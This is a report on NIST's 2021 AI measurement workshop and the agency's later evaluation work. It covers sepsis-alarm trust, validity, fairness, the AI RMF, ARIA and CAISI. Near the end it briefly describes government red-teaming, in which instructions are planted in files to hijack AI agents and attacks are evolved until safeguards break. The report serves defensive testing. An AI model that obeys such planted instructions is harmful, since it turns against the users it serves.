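The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did. To judge which group was right, one has to separate two ideas that a NIST panelist also told apart. Trust is a person's belief that a system is accurate and suitable. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that belief for a particular task. Either can exist without the other, as with a hospital alarm:

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
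|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Staff act on good warnings | Staff act on bad warnings and may stop checking for themselves |
| Not trusted | Staff ignore good warnings, and patients lose the benefit | Staff ignore bad warnings, and the hospital has wasted its money |

Raising trust in a system can do harm if the system isn't trustworthy, though it helps if it is. The speakers on the panel about humans therefore wanted trust to be calibrated, so that people rely on a system as much as it deserves. At Duke, only about 20% of patients with a score above 60% turned out to have sepsis, so a nurse who read the score as a probability would have trusted it too much. But a red card was still a good reason to look at the chart, and a nurse who ignored red cards would have missed real cases. Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much early on, but adjusted with experience.

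Some attempts to win trust may upset this balance. Bill Scherlis warned that a fluent explanation can make a system look more robust than it is. Hoffman objected to calling a machine a "team member" and agreed with a participant that such language can lead to too much trust. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the things to test during development.

Speakers disagreed on whether trust can be measured. A NIST panelist pointed to surveys that researchers use to quantify people's trust in robots. On the last day, Elish replied, in effect, that trust is a relationship and not a quantity. A survey score alone would not show whether people's trust is well calibrated, but testers could count how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. Someone who follows 90% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice trusts the system heavily but barely distinguishes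 good advice from bad. If they followed only 20% of the incorrect advice instead, their trust would be much better calibrated.

### Whether to count early or wait

Elish thought measurement both necessary and problematic, and advised people to leave room for uncertainty and "not quantify too soon". Margaret Burnett, the panel's moderator, explained that qualitative methods such as interviews and observation can uncover problems nobody thought to ask about. Their results are harder to compare, however. The Duke interviews, for example, showed that doctors found correct alerts useless. The designers might have missed this if they had used a survey that asked whether the alerts were accurate.

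Evaluators also have reason to set numbers early, because developers who wait for the results can choose whichever measure makes their system look best. The Duke team registered its outcomes in advance, set targets and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns against leaving researchers free to choose their analysis afterwards. Duke's approach suggests that evaluators should talk to users before choosing the measures, then fix the measures before the test. Hoffman went further than combining qualitative and quantitative methods, and called the distinction between them misguided.

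### Delight, understanding and four kinds of validity

Ben Carterette of Spotify wanted to measure delight, which he found difficult even to put into words. Few listeners press the "thumbs up" button, and not skipping a song is an indirect sign of delight at best. If listeners skipped less after Spotify tried a new way of choosing songs, for example, that alone would not show that they were more delighted. He examined the problem through four kinds of validity.

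- *Statistical validity* concerns whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.
- *Internal validity* concerns whether the new method caused it, rather than, say, a holiday.
- *External validity* concerns whether it would also happen with other listeners, in other countries or next year.
- *Construct validity* concerns whether skipping less means delight at all. The phone may simply be in a pocket.

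Carterette argued that researchers should worry less about the first two and more about external validity, and that they should model their uncertainty about the link between what they measure and what they want to know, even if they can then no longer name a winner on a leaderboard. This is reasonable for a music service, which can run many experiments and whose mistakes do little harm. It is riskier in medicine. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that without internal validity, a study cannot show what access to AI caused, and this remains uncertain for the deaths in San Diego.

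David Ferrucci faced a similar problem in measuring understanding. He gave examples of machines that did well on benchmarks but made mistakes that suggested they had not understood. He proposed defining understanding by the content a task requires, and testing spatial, temporal, causal and motivational content separately. For a story about a girl who hides a key before her brother comes home, the tester would ask where the key is, when she hid it, what will happen when her brother looks for it and why she hid it.

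This makes a vague quality testable, but someone still has to show that the answers reflect understanding. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on Ferrucci's causal questions agreed no more with scores on other causal tests than with scores on a vocabulary test, the questions might be measuring general reading skill.

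Few benchmark designers have solved this problem. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To illustrate a hidden flaw, they describe a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because calculators are forbidden. A high score on it does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

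*Evaluation Cards* (2026) notes that a quality a test measures well in people may not apply to AI systems, so borrowing tests from psychology does not fully solve the problem either. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam does not test, but testers cannot assume the same of a model.

### Fairness and interpretability

The panel on limitations discussed whether fairness has one universal definition. One panelist said it does not, but that a reasonable definition is needed to make progress. Another wanted a fair process, with a definition that suits each situation. Harsha Nori noted separately that some things people want from a model are incompatible.

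Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 20 of 100 in group B. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those people. It makes no mistakes in either group, but approves 50% of one and 20% of the other. If it must approve 35 in each, it has to reject 15 people in group A who would repay and accept 15 in group B who would not. A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

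Supporters of a common definition are still right that a company free to choose its own can pick one that makes its system look fair, and that outsiders cannot compare companies that use different definitions. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing one definition for each use, such as lending, without claiming that it holds everywhere. Even then, the metric may not measure what it is supposed to. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach, who showed that this happens routinely with fairness metrics.

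The same panel gave three accounts of interpretability, or how well people can understand a system's decisions. One panelist suggested a user study to see whether people understand why the system decided as it did. Another wanted engineers to build large systems from components that each make sense. A third thought a system need only be interpretable enough to satisfy the law. A system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others, since an engineer may understand every component of a program even if its users don't understand its decisions.

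Sepsis Watch is evidence against requiring interpretability in every system. Its designers gave interpretability low priority because doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause, and already rely on laboratory tests whose workings they don't fully understand. The designers gave staff a one-page sheet on the model's purpose, accuracy and limits. But nurses and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge to assess the model. Its decisions still had to be explained, and nurses had to search the charts for reasons to give the doctors.

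### When raters disagree

Tests of abstract qualities usually depend on human judgments, and people often disagree. Ellen Voorhees said that information retrieval researchers deal with this by using one person's judgment, a practice that not everyone accepts, particularly in language processing. Its advantages for ranking search engines are that it is cheap and that the same person judges every system.

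Others on her panel wanted to keep the disagreement. Suppose six of ten raters find a comment insulting and four don't. Majority rule makes "insulting" the right answer, so a system that assigns it a 99% probability scores better than one that assigns it 60%, although the second describes people's reactions more accurately. Bean and colleagues also advise against reducing subjective ratings to a single value, and recommend checking whether groups of raters differ. Disagreement was common in their own review, where agreement between two experts assessing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

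Keeping the whole distribution requires more raters, because ten give only a rough estimate. The standard error of that 60% is about 15 percentage points. Some disagreement is also error, which testers should correct. A panelist pointed out that practical needs differ from scientific ones when someone has to take responsibility for a decision. Sepsis experts often disagree about the same patient, yet a doctor must either give antibiotics or not. Duke's team adopted one set of criteria so that the software could act, and left the final diagnosis to the doctor.

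## What NIST was asked to do and what it did

### The requests

Most speakers described problems without saying who should solve them, but Jason Matheny was the main exception. According to NIST, he used his keynote to pass on four recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Two were for NIST to publish and regularly update standards and tools, one set for judging how much confidence to place in a model and one for testing whether AI is responsible. The third was for NIST to expand its testbeds. The fourth was for centers where independent third parties could test national-security systems that might affect "US persons". When someone asked what he meant by a testbed, Matheny said it included the data, the software, the platform and the experts who can interpret the system.

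When the moderator of the first panel asked how federal policy could help, panelists replied that companies struggle to build good test sets, especially for fairness and bias, and that the government could help build them and share computing power. They also wanted some capacity for third-party "glass-box" testing, in which testers examine a system's internal structure before designing their tests. For example, an outsider who can only submit loan applications may notice that a model rejects too many people from one district, but a tester with access to the model could look for the input responsible and build a test around it.

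Chuck Howell of MITRE borrowed an idea from avionics, where engineers must show that their testing tools are fit for purpose. He said that tools for investigating why an AI model gave an answer often fail this kind of scrutiny.

Members of the panel on metrics wanted a language for specifying what a machine-learning system should do and how much error is tolerable, and benchmarks that draw on several distributions of data. They also saw NIST as a reference point for reporting. Published scores would come with an account of how the developers achieved them and how much data and computing they used, since two models that both score 90% are hardly equivalent if one needed a hundred times the computing.

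Speakers on the software panel were less sure that the field was ready for standards. David Pitman of Google liked model cards, which are short documents describing what a model does and how well it performs, but he saw little consensus and thought NIST could work with industry to build it. Harsha Nori warned that standardizing so early was hard and that any standard would have to be flexible. Pin-Yu Chen suggested using formal guidelines in the meantime. Matheny's recommendations are still compatible with this advice, since a standard that NIST refreshes regularly can start out incomplete.

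### The fate of the draft's plans

In the read-ahead draft for the workshop, NIST had already promised a series of talks held every two weeks, a conference, a handbook and a software testbed.

The talk series has the best-documented link to the workshop. NIST calls it a "follow-on" to this workshop and the National Academies one. Ellen Voorhees gave the first talk on July 29, 2021, six weeks after the workshop closed. The schedule runs to September 2025 and includes 12 of the workshop's 44 panelists and two moderators, Nicholas Carlini and Soheil Feizi. Some continued their arguments from June, with José Hernández-Orallo speaking on measuring capabilities and Robert Hoffman on psychometrics. No talk in 2021 had language models or generative AI in its title, but 8 of the 19 talks held in 2024 did.

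Calling the series a "follow-on" overstates even this link to the workshop. The draft, dated the day before the workshop, already described the series, including its 50-minute talks and 10 minutes of questions. The workshop may have supplied speakers and an audience, but the idea for the series came earlier.

The planned conference, TRUC (the AI Trustworthiness Conference), was modeled on the TREC search evaluations. Participants would test systems on common data with common metrics, then meet to compare experiences. NIST credited the proposal to the National Academies workshop. The AIME Handbook was to collect reproducible case studies from different fields. Outside contributors could revise them as programmers revise shared code. Neither name appears on NIST's current measurement page or in the agency's March 2026 overview of its AI work.

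NIST has produced something close to the handbook. It opened an online resource center for trustworthy AI in March 2023, according to NIST (2024), and the site now contains a "Metrology Center", a catalogue of metrics and measurement methods. Each entry defines a metric or method and lists the stages of a system's life at which it applies and the quality it bears on, such as safety or privacy. Anyone can propose an entry by submitting a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the review is public. The catalogue is recognizably the kind of "metrologist's guide to AI" that Elham Tabassi had hoped for in 2020.

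However, it lacks the handbook's case studies, which would have helped users choose. A hospital can find one fairness formula that compares approval rates and another that tests whether a decision would change if the patient belonged to a different group, but it can't tell from the formulas alone which to use. NIST also states that listing a metric or tool does not mean the agency endorses it or has validated it, so Howell's problem of unqualified tools remains.

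The testbed, Dioptra, continued under its own name. At the time of the workshop, NIST described it as pre-release software for experimenting with attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them, and asked for comments. NIST released a fuller version in July 2024. Security teams can use it to see how much an attack lowers a model's accuracy, but it is only the software part of what Matheny meant by a testbed.

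### Where the AI Risk Management Framework came from

NIST's best-known publication on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It has much in common with the workshop, but this does not show that the framework came out of it.

The official history doesn't support that. NIST asked the public for ideas on July 29, 2021, the same day as the first talk, in a notice in the Federal Register (2021). To explain the framework's origin, NIST cited the instruction from Congress, the National Security Commission's recommendations and the 2019 federal plan for AI standards. It did not cite the workshop there. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists the later steps:

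- a workshop in October 2021 and a concept paper in December;
- a first draft and a second workshop in March 2022;
- a second draft in August 2022 and a third workshop in October;
- version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

When NIST (2021) announced the concept paper, it named the public comments and the October workshop as the paper's inputs, but not the June workshop. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page about public engagement, mentions workshops only in general terms.

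There is some evidence on the other side. In the June draft, NIST planned a "Trust/Risk framework" for assessing AI that would use the metrics and methods from AIME. The planning team therefore saw measurement and risk management as parts of one program. Panelists in the NIST sessions also wanted a risk-based evaluation framework that would be easy to implement. Some of the same people worked on both the workshop and the framework. Tabassi opened the workshop and went on to lead the framework's development, while Mark Przybocki moderated the NIST panels and was the contact for the request for information six weeks later.

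The draft divided trustworthiness into accuracy, bias mitigation, explainability and interpretability, privacy, resilience and security, reliability, robustness, and safety. The July notice lists the same eight items and adds the mitigation of harmful uses. But NIST wrote the first list before the panels met, so the match reflects the agency's own vocabulary and is weak evidence of the workshop's influence. The workshop probably informed the framework through the people who took part in both, but this record does not show that any particular passage would have been different without it.

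### The Measure function

The framework has four functions. *Govern* covers an organization's policies and responsibilities, *Map* covers how it understands a system's context and risks, *Measure* covers how it assesses those risks, and *Manage* covers what it does about them. A hospital with a sepsis alarm might apply the four parts of *Measure* as follows.

1. It chooses metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and records any risks that it will not or cannot measure.
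2. It tests the alarm for reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and the framework's other qualities, in conditions like those on its wards.
3. It tracks known and new risks over time and gives staff and patients a way to report problems.
4. It asks users and medical experts whether the measurements were any use.

The first step accommodates Madeleine Clare Elish's plea not to quantify too soon, since a hospital can follow the framework while admitting that it has no number for something like trust. The framework's weakness is that NIST sets no pass marks, so two hospitals could follow the steps, choose different metrics and reach opposite decisions about the same alarm. The framework also lacks the tested metrics that, according to the June draft, would feed into it.

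In a separate passage, AI RMF 1.0 names seven challenges in measuring risk. Most have a close counterpart in the workshop.

| Challenge in AI RMF 1.0 | Nearest point at the workshop |
|---|---|
| Third-party software, hardware and data | Partial: the last panel wanted records of where data came from |
| Tracking emergent risks | Eric Horvitz on continuous monitoring; Lora Aroyo on "unknown unknowns" |
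| Availability of reliable metrics | Several panels, including Hernández-Orallo on averages |
| Different stages of the AI lifecycle | Sanjeev Mohindra on assessment before and after deployment |
| Real-world settings | Nicolas Papernot on models tested in isolation; Jane Pinelis on operational tests |
| Inscrutability | Daniela Rus on the difficulty of seeing why a system made a decision |
| Human baseline | The last panel, on showing that a system saves time or money |

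The first row is the weakest match. NIST's concerns there include that a developer and its customer may measure risk differently, or that the developer may not disclose its methods. For example, a bank that buys a credit model may have no way to relate the seller's figures to its own risks. The workshop's speakers included people who built systems and people who tested them, but they said little about the relationship between developers and customers.

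Several problems raised at the workshop have no entry of their own among the seven. These include test sets that become less useful as they are reused, human raters who disagree about the right answer, and researchers who cannot get data that companies can buy. These problems matter most to people who design evaluations, whereas NIST wrote the framework mainly for organizations that manage products. This difference in audience explains the omissions better than any disagreement with the speakers. The problems that appear in both are weak evidence that the workshop influenced the framework, because problems such as inscrutability were already widely known by 2021.

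### GenAI and ARIA

NIST started two evaluation programs in 2024. It announced GenAI on April 29 and ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) on May 28, although its measurement page dates the ARIA announcement to July 26. GenAI continues NIST's older style of shared technical tests, now for systems that produce or detect synthetic text, images, video and code.

ARIA is closer to what Elish and Hoffman had asked for, because it tests systems at three levels. In *model testing*, evaluators check a system's answers to prepared prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to make it fail. In *field testing*, people use it much as they normally would and then answer questions about the experience. A travel assistant might pass model testing with correct facts, fail red teaming when someone tricks it into recommending a closed road, and fail field testing because users misread its directions.

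Such different results are hard to combine. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposed "measurement trees" to combine them and used the trees in CoRIx, an index that draws on all three kinds of test. The data form a tree's leaves, each node above them represents a quality, and a chosen rule, such as the average, summarizes everything below that node. Craig Greenberg of NIST had moderated the 2021 panel on metrics.

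The simplest example has four results: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two belong to one quality and the last two to another, each quality averages 2, and the top of the tree is also 2. If the 1 stands alone and the other three are grouped together, the qualities average 1 and 2.33, and the top falls to 1.67. If the maximum is used instead of the average, the top is 3 under either grouping. Readers can see these choices in a tree and object to them, but an ordinary index would hide them.

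Trees also make ranking harder. Under the paper's definition, one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every node. If system A does better on prepared prompts and system B does better in field testing, neither ranks above the other, and a buyer choosing between them still has to decide which branch matters more. A tree provides the sort of profile Hernández-Orallo wanted in 2021, but not the simple, additive score that the same panel had praised. Greenberg and colleagues concede that, without better ways to handle uncertainty, trees are more suitable for describing models than for comparing them.

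The connection to the workshop is again through people and themes. Greenberg and colleagues present their method as a response to recent calls for broader evaluation and discuss two such calls, from 2023 and 2024. By then many researchers outside NIST were arguing for sociotechnical testing, so the agency could have encountered the argument without holding its own workshop.

### CAISI and outside access

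The request for outside access made more progress after language models became a national-security concern. The Vice President announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST (2026) describes agreements that give CAISI privileged access to frontier labs' models before and after release. The labs also waive their terms of service so testers can try to break a model's safeguards. Other agreements let CAISI use private benchmarks from organizations such as METR and RAND.

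CAISI measures general abilities such as programming and mathematics, and leads a group of federal agencies that assesses dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It also tests Chinese models. NIST's news items include a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute.

Some of this work addresses objections that Papernot and Chen had raised about security tests. To study agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, CAISI built an imitation office system with thousands of realistic files. Its testers then planted instructions to hijack the agent. A second system evolves attacks by varying the promising ones and keeping those that work best, and it records how much effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST says that fixed security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker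 who adapts. For example, if a model resists 100 known attacks but yields to a new one after 20 attempts, the number of attempts is more useful to the model's owner than the number of attacks it resisted.

CAISI is not the kind of testing center that Matheny's fourth recommendation described. It is part of the government, not an independent third party. It mainly evaluates what a commercial model could help an adversary do, whereas the recommendation concerned national-security systems that might affect US persons. A surveillance program that misidentifies citizens would clearly fall within such a center's work, but CAISI's listed evaluations do not cover such programs. Access to models also does not necessarily allow glass-box testing, and NIST's description does not specify whether testers may examine a model's internal workings.

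### Test data under lock

In 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which returns to the agency's old method of testing models on sequestered data. It has two tracks. Data providers submit a data set that nobody else can obtain and a meaningful task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data and metrics. The first three tasks test models that handle both images and text on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

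This partly meets the first panel's request for help with test sets. NIST does not have to create every data set itself, and a laboratory with unusual images can find out which model works best on them without publishing them. The arrangement might also suit hospitals, although it would not give academics the access to records that Marzyeh Ghassemi wanted. NIST says that the closed environment makes test data less likely to end up in training data. A model that excels on one laboratory's genomic images may still fail on another's. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away.

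### Standards four years later

NIST did not act on the subject of Panel 11 until March 2025, when it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that a private standards body can take over and develop. One of the first two topics was the documentation of models and data sets, which is close to what Pitman wanted. The other was testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

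NIST (2025) published an outline of the TEVV text and took comments for the first full draft until September 12, 2025. The text is meant to help practitioners design tests for their own systems and to work alongside existing international standards on AI testing. Makers of hiring software and drone software could follow the same procedure and end up with different tests. Nori had recommended this flexibility, and it agrees with the planning team's view that no single metric can serve all of AI. In March 2026, a full draft was still among NIST's next steps.

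CAISI's guidelines came sooner, much as Chen had suggested. By March 2026 it had released draft practices meant to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST had also published documents on statistical models for evaluation and on monitoring after deployment. The draft practices address the metrics panel's question of how a developer achieved a result, but none of these documents requires developers to answer it.

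In the same overview, NIST matches most of its AI projects to items in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Two of those projects, GenAI and ARIA, began more than a year before the plan, so a match doesn't show that the plan prompted a project. Similarly, the lack of a reference to the workshop doesn't rule out that it had an influence. The plan had a clearer effect on the AI RMF. The White House used it to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST listed a revised framework among its coming work.

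### The aims of 2021 and the aims now

NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* still closely resembles the 2021 draft. It says "super intelligence (SI)" instead of AI, following a September 2026 executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the older term. Three of its four aims are to advance measurement science, run evaluations and contribute to voluntary standards. The fourth concerns technical guidelines, which the draft had put under helping others to measure. Building a community is no longer on the numbered list, though NIST mentions it further down the page.

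In 2021 NIST planned to analyze "metrics and measurement methods". It now says "quantitative and qualitative metrics and measurement methods", a change that would have pleased Hoffman. Its account of past work has changed less. NIST still says its evaluations have typically measured accuracy and robustness, and it describes measurements of bias, interpretability and transparency as "under investigation".
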